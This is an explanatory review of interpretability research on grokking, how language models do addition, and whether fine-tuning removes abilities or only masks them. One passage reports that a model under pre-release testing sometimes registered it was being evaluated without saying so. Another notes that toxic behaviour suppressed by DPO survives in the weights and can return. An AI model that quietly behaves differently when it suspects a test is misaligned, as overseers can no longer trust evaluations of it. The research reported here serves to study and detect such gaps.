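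Two new phenomena follow from the idea of a critical size, the first of which is "ungrokking". The team trained networks on all pairs modulo 113 until they were perfect, then continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the team had only removed examples. As the theory predicts, the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, because changing the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

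The second phenomenon is "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The team trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12–16% of the table. At least six ended up semi-grokked, and one of them reached 83%. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalizing fully. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allows it but does not require it.

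An earlier result from Nanda and colleagues fits the theory less well. They trained networks on 30% of the pairs modulo 53, only about 840 examples. The networks didn't generalize with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5. They guessed that such a small table is easy to memorize, so only strong weight decay favours the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay shouldn't change the eventual outcome. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the networks with weaker weight decay needed more time, but nobody seems to have checked this.

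Ungrokking is still the best evidence for any of the explanations, because Varma and colleagues predicted this surprising behaviour and then found it. It mainly supports their claim about which solution the network ends up using. They assume that the generalizing circuit is slow to learn, and list the reason as an open question.

### From lazy learning to feature learning

One possible reason is that the network first relies on the features it started with. Training is "lazy" when it barely changes how the neurons respond to inputs and mostly changes how the network combines their responses. Random features can be enough to memorize a training set, but generalizing on modular addition from limited data requires features such as waves, which the network has to build. Researchers call this building process "rich" learning or feature learning.

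Researchers usually tell lazy and rich networks apart with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step that corrects one output changes each of the others. The table stays constant in a lazy network and changes in a rich one. Pracher and colleagues report in their survey of earlier work that in 2024 Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues induced or removed grokking in polynomial regression, image recognition and modular addition by adjusting a setting that controls how lazy a network is. This is good evidence that laziness can cause the delay, but it doesn't explain what makes the features change once the network has fitted its training data.

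Pracher and colleagues propose that the cause is a small error that weight decay leaves behind. Their theory covers networks without biases that minimize squared error. Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs of such a network towards zero, so they never quite reach their targets, even if every answer is right. As long as the kernel stays constant, the fraction of the target that remains missing in a given direction is

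Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is the weight decay (suitably scaled), D is 2 for a network with one hidden layer, and Λ measures how easily training can change the outputs in that direction. If λ is 0.01, a direction with Λ = 1 misses 2% of its target, and one with Λ = 0.01 misses 67%. The fractional errors are therefore largest where the existing features are least suited to the task. These errors continue to change the features, which increases Λ for the waves that the task requires, until the answers to the test pairs change.

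The team saw such a change in a network that adds modulo 97. The periodic pattern in its kernel became stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. The calculation is incomplete, though, because it follows only one wave at a time and assumes without proof that correcting the outputs along a wave makes that wave easier to learn.

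### Competition among frequencies

He and colleagues study individual neurons. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and these frequencies compete during training in a process the team compares to a lottery. A frequency's magnitude grows fastest if it starts out large and if the frequency's output phase starts close to double its input phase. Growth also speeds up as the magnitude increases, so a small initial advantage can decide which frequency the neuron ends up with.

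The proof covers the early training of networks with small initial weights and neurons that square their inputs. It explains where the frequencies come from, but not why generalization is late. The explanation for the delay comes from an experiment with a ReLU network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2. At first all frequencies grow, and their mixture fits the training pairs. Then the leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

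This resembles the modulo-113 run, with two important differences. The weights of the modulo-23 network are still growing overall when its test loss drops, so shrinking weights are not a reliable sign that a network is about to generalize. The modulo-23 network also gets most test pairs right once it has memorized the training set. It adds its two input vectors, so it must give 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 the same answer, and about three-quarters of the test pairs are mirror images of training pairs. The delay only affects the other quarter.

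### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors can stop a network without weight decay before it has generalized, and that preventing these errors allows it to grok. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. Softmax adds up one term for each possible answer. If the right answer's term is scaled to 1, a wrong answer with a logit 17 lower contributes about 0.00000004, which can disappear from the sum. Once this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's logit up.

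This helps explain why weight decay matters so much in practice, since it keeps the logits from growing without limit. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that when they calculated the loss less precisely, a one-layer network developed "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that some researchers have proposed as a cause of grokking. Many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so the spikes are not necessary for grokking. Rounding in the softmax can't be a general cause of the delay either, because the theory of Pracher and colleagues predicts a delay with squared error, which involves no softmax.

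### How long the delay lasts

Two studies from 2026 measured how the timing depends on the training settings. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined the two tasks with three widths and four values each for the share of data, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay. Of these, 356 finished training and 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those 297, the best-fitting formula for the number of steps was

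T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalization about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T.

Pracher and colleagues varied only the learning rate and the weight decay, but much more finely. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 updates, on a grid of 84 by 90 settings, or 7,560 in total. Their theory predicts that the onset of generalization is proportional to

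1 / (ηλ)

because the features change at a speed set by the product of the two. The onset times followed this rule across the grokking region. A grid of 1,890 small transformers gave the same scaling, although transformers violate the assumptions of the theory.

The grid also had the predicted regions. With a small product, the networks were still memorizing when training ended. Too much weight decay kept them from generalizing or even from fitting the training data, and very high learning rates made training unstable. The team fitted the boundaries between these regions to the results, so the agreement confirms the boundaries' shape but not their exact position.

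The exponents differ between the two studies. Doubling both the learning rate and the weight decay should make generalization four times as fast according to Pracher and colleagues, but only 2.2 times as fast according to Kataria. Kataria's figure is probably less reliable as a description of grokking. The fit leaves out the 59 networks that didn't generalize in time, which were concentrated at low weight decay. Half of the configurations also trained on 70% or 97% of the table. Nanda and colleagues found that their modulo-113 transformer generalized immediately with 60% or more, so many of these networks may have generalized with little delay.

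The formula is also unlikely to hold when data is scarce. It implies that going from 30% to 29% of the table would increase the time by about 7%, far less than the 40–50% that Power and colleagues found on permutations.

Kataria also conjectures that below a critical weight decay of about 1, memorization is stable and generalization is suppressed however long training lasts. The data don't support the claim about training length. Fewer than 60% of the networks with a weight decay of 0.1 generalized, but some did, and the others trained for only 150,000 steps. Power and colleagues' million-step run would also have counted as a failure if it had been stopped at that point.

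### Grokking without weight decay

That run had no weight decay, which is a problem for every explanation that depends on weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay from their transformer, however, it memorized its training pairs and never generalized. Its excluded loss didn't rise, so it apparently never formed the circuit. All their networks grokked with dropout rates of 20% or 50% instead of weight decay, but none did with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Varma and colleagues accept that grokking without weight decay leaves their account incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself is weakly biased toward efficient circuits, which would explain why such grokking is possible but slow.

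A mathematical model shows that a delay needs no such preference for small weights. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a simple classifier with two kinds of input. One input, the core feature, always reveals the right label but has a very small size ε. The other d inputs are random noise, which the classifier can use to fit its n training examples. It learns to use the noise quickly, because those inputs are large. The weight on the core feature is the product of two numbers that both start small, so it grows slowly at first and then faster. When n is larger than d, the time until the classifier generalizes is proportional to

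1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, this is 500 units of training time. Raising ε to 0.1 reduces it to 50. A further factor depends on the initial weights and the accuracy required. Simulations without weight decay reached 95% test accuracy at about the predicted time. When ε was 0.01, a weight decay of just 0.001 prevented the classifier from ever reaching 95%, because it suppressed the core feature too strongly.

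Weight decay is therefore not always necessary for grokking and can even prevent it. However, the model doesn't explain Power and colleagues' run, because the model's useful feature is there from the start and only has to become stronger, while an arithmetic network has to build its waves.

Feature learning isn't necessary for delayed generalization either. Pracher and colleagues cite a proof that ridge regression, a linear method with weight decay and fixed features, can also generalize long after it has fitted its training data. A closely related linear model has the same 1/(ηλ) scaling, so timing alone can't show that a network is learning features. Researchers have to look inside the network to show that, and the most detailed evidence of this kind comes from small networks trained on modular addition with weight decay. The three phases describe those networks well, but a similar learning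 curve on another task could have a different cause.

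## Arithmetic in pretrained language models: how far the Fourier account carries over

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found Fourier features in a copy of GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's 2019 model, that they had fine-tuned on addition. It wasn't obvious that a language model would use such features, because it learns to add from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around, and arithmetic is only a small part of its training data.

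The model has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. The questions were phrased like "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, so every answer was a single token. After fine-tuning, the model got 99.74% of held-out questions right.

### Rough size and last digit

The team used the logit lens to follow the answer through the model. It applies the model's final matrix to the vector at an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

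The team then converted the output of each attention layer and each MLP into logits in the same way. Some outputs raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers.

The most prominent fast waves in these logits have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Together they determine the last digit. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5.) Slower waves, with periods of up to 520, indicate the rough size of the answer. Both are necessary. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.00007 lower at 109, so a little noise can hide the difference. A wave of period 10 is 0.19 lower at 109, but it is as high at 98 and 118 as at 108, so slower waves have to rule those out.

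The key frequencies vary with the random seed in small networks trained to add modulo 113, but in GPT-2-XL they match the decimal system, presumably because its training text is full of decimal numbers.

To test whether the model relies on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered either the slow or the fast ones out of the outputs of its layers. The dividing line was a period of about 10:

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
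|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. When the low-frequency Fourier components were removed from the MLPs, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. It was off by less than 6 when the high-frequency components were removed from attention.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainder. The claim about size is well supported, but it is less clear that attention is mainly responsible for the last digit. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but once they are gone from attention, also removing them from the MLPs lowers it by another 51, so the MLPs can partly compensate for attention. The filters also act on waves over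 the candidate answers, so they show what the answer depends on but not how the model calculates it from the two inputs.

### What pretraining contributes

The same periods appear in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL and other pretrained models. A GPT-2-XL model trained on addition from random weights did not develop these periodic patterns in its embeddings or logits. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

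The difference was larger in GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights. Trained from random weights, it got 54% of the test questions right. When the team gave it pretrained number embeddings, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

The experiment is strong evidence that pretrained embeddings help, but it doesn't show that the waves are the reason, because the embeddings also group numbers by size. Zhou and colleagues also stopped training once it had converged. A longer run might have led to grokking and produced waves from random weights too.

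Fine-tuning might have created the mechanism, so the team also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning them, prompting each with four worked examples. The same periods stood out in their logits. The team could not access the internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had only their wrong answers, all of which were off by a multiple of 10. These errors are weak evidence for waves, because any method that handles the last digit separately can produce them, including column addition with a forgotten carry.

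### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed that language models use the Clock algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

A helix is a circle that also rises as it turns, like a spiral staircase. In the proposed representation, the model's internal vector for a number a is approximately

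h(a) = C × B(a)

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) is a list of nine numbers: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 36, for instance, is six tenths of the way round the circle with period 10 and 36 hundredths of the way round the one with period 100. The first entry of the list, a itself, provides the rise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by activation patching. If GPT-J were adding 20 and 45, for example, they would replace its vector for 20 with the helix's prediction for 36 and measure how much the logit of 81 rose. At the best layer, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector. A polynomial with as many terms gave 3.09. Using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most gave 6.13, so the helix captures what matters for addition better than a method that keeps as much variance as possible. A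 helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, which makes it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variance.

### How much of the Clock is there

In GPT-J, addition seems to proceed in stages:

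1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19–27 turn that helix into logits.

At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b restored more of the right answer at the last position than the 27 directions of greatest variance did. The 1% of neurons that matter most were enough for 80% accuracy when the rest were set to their averages. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of their performance.

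Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the second stage, which is the one that would make this a Clock. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric formula for the cosine of a sum, but they have not found the multiplication this requires. The Pizza algorithm would also produce waves in a + b, so we can't tell from the waves alone which method GPT-J uses. The evidence supports a helix for each number and a helix for the sum, so it is fair to call GPT-J "Clock-like", but the tests don't establish that it uses the Clock algorithm.

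The account also fits Llama3.1-8B least well, although it is the best of the three models at addition. Its helix for a + b restored less of the answer than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely uses a modified algorithm.

They offer a reason for using circles rather than a line alone. When GPT-J's number vectors are reduced to their 50 main directions and projected onto the best-fitting line, a straight line explains 99.7% of the variance. Yet adding positions along that line gives the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. Small errors in position can move the result to a neighbouring number, and the faster waves can correct this.

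### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and found no single algorithm. In their account, the models combine many simple rules, each of which applies to some problems and slightly raises the scores of suitable answers.

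For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No single neuron identifies 158, but their combined contributions give it the highest logit. About 200 neurons in each later layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule of this kind. A match required an overlap of more than 60% between the problems that activated the neuron most and those the rule covers.

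The team then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems the rule covers, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply.

The rules explain the model's mistakes less well than its correct answers. On average, more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, the opposite of what the team expected. In total, though, the neurons raised the right answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

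### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues looked at the activity after it. If a neuron receives a wave of period 10 and the nonlinear function suppresses the wave's lower half, the neuron is active for some last digits and silent for others, which looks like a rule about last digits. A wave with a long period can similarly look like a rule about a range of numbers.

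Switching off neurons therefore can't show which account is right, because removing the neurons most active on a problem should spoil the answer whether they act as separate rules or as samples of a wave.

The accounts do conflict over whether the model forms a single representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that later layers read the answer from a helix for a + b. In the heuristics account, the answer appears only when many independent contributions add up in the logits. GPT-J's helix for the sum is good evidence for an intermediate representation in that model. But Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that don't cover all the problems they should, and a clean rotation wouldn't leave such gaps. They call the Fourier account a partial view, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be one of several methods working together. Across the four operations, the heuristics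 account seems to fit the evidence better, since the helix is least adequate outside addition and subtraction.

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computes a two-digit sum and found parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, which leaves only 95. This is consistent with both accounts, because the paths resemble the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL, but a range rule and a last-digit rule would combine in the same way.

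All of these findings may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. The open models in these studies represent each two- or three-digit number as a single token. Google's Gemma-2-9B has a separate token for each digit, so it needs another method to combine the digits.

### Grokking on chains of facts

Grokking also occurs when a network learns to combine facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts linking it to other entities. The training data also included some of the conclusions that follow from two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers tested whether the network could complete new conclusions without writing down the intermediate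 step.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new conclusions was at most 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. The team showed the network 5% of the facts only individually, never as part of a conclusion, and it had still not learned to combine them after 2 million steps.

To find out why, the team used the logit lens and a form of activation patching in which they changed one input token and copied the resulting activity into a normal run. The finished circuit has two stages. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the linking entity, Michelle, at layer 5. The upper layers use Michelle and the second relation to look up the second fact.

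When grokking began, the logit lens already detected the linking entity at layer 5, but changing the activity there had little effect on the answer. The effect of changing it grew during grokking. The network therefore had the result of the first step long before it used it, and the second step formed late.

This circuit explains the failure on the facts set aside. The upper layers can't access the facts stored in the lower layers, so they need their own copy of every fact that serves as a second step. Training encourages them to store only the facts that appear in that role. As this explanation predicts, the linking entity still appears at layer 5 for the facts set aside. Making layers share weights, so that both stages could use the same stored facts, improved generalization to these facts. This is better evidence than the circuit diagram alone because the intervention changed the supposed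 cause and had the expected effect.

A comparison task provides a further check. To decide which of two people is older, a network can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it needs only one store of facts. The same kind of transformer also grokked this task, and it did generalize to facts it had seen only individually.

### Data ratios and pretraining

Wang and colleagues explain the timing with the circuit efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues. Suppose there are N facts and φ training conclusions for each fact. A memorizing circuit has to store

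N + φN

items, while the two-stage circuit stores at most 2N. With φ = 7.2, that is 8.2N against 2N. A higher ratio makes the general solution relatively cheaper, and the networks did generalize sooner. At φ = 18, accuracy on new conclusions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities while keeping φ fixed made no qualitative difference, since both totals grow in proportion to N.

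The team presents this as a correction to the idea of a critical training set size, but the logic is the same. Unlike in modular addition, the general solution also has to store the facts, so only the number of conclusions per fact matters.

This makes grokking in pretraining hard to predict, because ordinary text has no controlled ratio of facts to conclusions. Muckatira and colleagues' study of grammatical phenomena doesn't identify a general circuit replacing a memorizing one. For arithmetic, the evidence suggests a gradual process. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B between training steps 23,000 and 143,000 and found that its final heuristic neurons accumulated steadily. Neurons already in their final roles accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each checkpoint, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had displaced an earlier mechanism.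 The study can't rule out an abrupt change before step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance.

### The retreat from complete explanations

Researchers still can't fully explain how language models do two-digit addition, one of the simplest tasks the models perform. Meanwhile, several of the largest interpretability teams have changed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Nanda had earlier led the study of the modulo-113 network.

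Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, which Lindsey describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says it did so because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate why its models have behaved badly.

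Some newer methods describe a model's internal state without explaining the computation behind it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being evaluated without saying so. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

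Cammarata offers a more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Research on arithmetic suggests that understanding individual neurons would help less than it seems, because Nikankin and colleagues could already assign a rule to 91% of the neurons that matter most, and the main dispute is about how those neurons work together.

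## Fine-tuning that appears to remove an ability: compiled programs and toxic text

A fine-tuned model that stops doing something may have lost the ability or may still have it without showing it. These cases are hard to tell apart in a large language model, because researchers seldom know how the original ability worked. Jain, Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) by fine-tuning small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They found that fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added a small change on top of it, which they call a wrapper.

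### A program compiled into a transformer

Some of these networks got their original ability without any training. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It converts operations that treat each position separately into MLPs, and operations that collect information from other positions into attention heads (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, *Tracr*, 2023).

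One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "xacx", an MLP first marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The network's residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction. Every quantity has its own dimensions, so a researcher knows where to find it.

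Jain and colleagues built a network by compiling a program that counts the a's in a string, then fine-tuned the network to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. If that amount is 3, a string with 4 a's has 7 b's, and the network can answer correctly by counting the a's and adding 3. On a string with 4 a's and 2 b's, this shortcut would give 7 instead of 2.

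The network used the shortcut when the fine-tuning data allowed it. At a learning rate of 0.01, a network fine-tuned only on strings with the fixed difference got 98.3% of such strings right, but only 0.2% of strings without it. It still attended to the a's. When the fine-tuning data didn't contain the fixed difference, the network learned to count b's and got 98.8% right.

The researchers then looked for the part of the network that converted the old count into the new answer. In a network that had learned the shortcut, deleting one weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. The network still gave many different answers afterwards, so the gain did not come from just repeating a common number.

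### Abilities learned from a grammar

The same team trained transformers with about 3 million weights from scratch on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Such a grammar starts with one symbol and keeps replacing symbols with others, choosing at random among fixed rules, until only letters remain. Tokens in front of each string specified a task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions. The networks learned five kinds of task.

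Jain and colleagues varied how much practice a network got at counting b's before they fine-tuned it on that task alone. Again, some of the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut, this time exactly one more b than a. The table gives accuracy before and after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, on strings where the shortcut fails:

| Share of b's in earlier counting practice | Shortcut in fine-tuning data | Counting a's | Counting b's |
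|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | never | 100% → 10.2% | 27.1% → 99.8% |
| 0.1% | always | 100% → 17.5% | 27.1% → 0% |
| 30% | never | 100% → 97.5% | 99.9% → 100% |
| 30% | always | 100% → 41.2% | 99.9% → 19.6% |

Judging by their answers, the networks in the first two rows had nearly lost the ability to count a's. The researchers tested whether they had by pruning, probing and retraining the networks.

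The pruning test used gradients to estimate which neurons, if deleted, would most reduce the error at counting a's. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting only 5–15 neurons recovered this ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. Choosing neurons this way favours improvement on the old task, but deleting a few neurons seems unlikely to build a counter that was not already there.

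Linear probes gave similar results. In most settings, a probe could read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's activity about as well as from the original's. This is weaker evidence, since a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) sets a stricter test for whether post-training has suppressed something or destroyed it. It combines probes with steering, and compares the probes' directions with random directions of the same size, to distinguish a quantity that the network computes but blocks from one it never computes.

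The retraining test trained the networks to count a's again. Those with more earlier training on counting b's recovered within 100–1,000 steps, and those with the least took about 3,000. A network that had learned to count b's but not a's needed 4,500 steps, and a higher learning rate, to learn to count a's. This is strong evidence that the old counter survived in the first group, but weak evidence that it survived in the second, where the ability seemed most thoroughly gone. The second group's head start of about 1,500 steps could come from remnants of the old counter rather than an intact one.

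The team also tried to remove the ability on purpose by training networks to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Retraining was still faster than learning from scratch, and probes could still find the number of a's.

### A test on children's stories

Counting letters is very different from using ordinary language, so Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and retraining with models of 91 million weights that write short children's stories. Each training story came with an instruction that could ask for features such as dialogue or a plot twist. The team then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists.

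The most effective method removed all stories with twists and attached the instruction for a twist to stories that had none. When asked for a twist, the two resulting models, which differed in learning rate, wrote one in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, and the control did so in 31%. The control took 3,000 steps to reach 81%.

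Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% could easily be chance. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30–300 steps of retraining to a level the control never reached. Probes also recognized twists nearly as well in the fine-tuned models as in the original, and much better than in the control.

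### When the old ability did change

The learning rate mainly determined whether the old ability survived. At a learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning distorted the compiled counter's attention pattern, and retraining at a low rate did not restore it. In the grammar networks, probes detected less of the old count when the learning rate was higher and the network had little earlier practice at the new task.

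In another compiled program, the learning rate affected whether fine-tuning reused an ability or overwrote it. The program sorts the letters in a string and reads out the fifth largest, and the researchers fine-tuned it to read out a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the network kept the sorting step, changed the reading step, and got 91.1% right. At a rate a thousand times higher, it got 99.3% right, but fine-tuning distorted the sorting step. The wrapper hypothesis therefore applies to fine-tuning at a learning rate well below that of the original training, which is the usual practice, but it is not a general limit on what fine-tuning can do.

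### Whether compiled networks resemble trained ones

*InterpBench* (2024), a set of test networks for interpretability methods, does not use Tracr's networks directly because they differ so much from trained ones. Most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, and there is no superposition, the overlap that occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". One of their experiments shows how easily training departs from the written program. They took a compiled network that sorts numbers and trained only a matrix that compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original stored each number's target position as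 a choice among separate dimensions, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity.

This makes the single-weight result look less general, because one weight may be enough to redirect the old count if that count has its own dimension. The grammar and story models learned their abilities through ordinary training, and their results support the broader claim that old abilities can survive fine-tuning. These results don't show that a wrapper in a large model would be small or easy to find.

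### Toxic text and value vectors

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same kind of change in GPT-2 medium, a real language model with 24 layers, after tuning it to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. DPO makes the preferred continuation more probable relative to the other, compared with a frozen copy of the original model, by minimizing

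−log σ(β log(p₊/q₊) − β log(p₋/q₋))

where p and q are the probabilities under the tuned model and the frozen copy, the signs mark the preferred and the other continuation, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

To find where toxicity comes from, the team treated each MLP as a sum over its 4,096 neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Here x is the residual stream and mᵢ is the activity of neuron i, which depends on how well x matches the neuron's "key vector". When the neuron is active, it adds its "value vector" vᵢ to the residual stream. Multiplying a value vector by the model's final matrix shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. Some value vectors promote swear words, and others promote insults such as "idiots" and "losers".

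The researchers trained a linear probe that recognized toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. They tested the model on 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text and scored the output with an automatic classifier. Subtracting just one of the 128 vectors from the last layer's activity reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO reduced it to 0.208.

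DPO had barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the value vectors linked to toxicity, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the neurons that use those vectors had become less active because the residual stream reaching them had moved away from their key vectors. Lee and colleagues describe this shift as a learned offset that bypasses the toxic vectors.

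The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors there moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still produce it because GPT-2's activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU, gives inactive neurons slightly negative activity. If a value vector changes by −δ and the neuron's activity is −0.1, the change adds 0.1δ to the residual stream. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, so these small contributions add up to a shift along the offset.

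Because the toxic vectors remain in the model, the suppressed behaviour can return.

As with a wrapper, the old machinery survives, but the change is spread over many layers, while the wrappers in the smaller networks were concentrated in a few weights or neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's comparison with a frozen copy of the model discourages large local changes. They did not test this, and the studies also differ in model size, task and whether the data contained a shortcut.

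### How much the toxic neurons explain

The offset account makes a prediction: reducing the activity of the toxic neurons alone should reproduce much of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They took each original model and set the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores, along with those from a second experiment on a much larger set of neurons:

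| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

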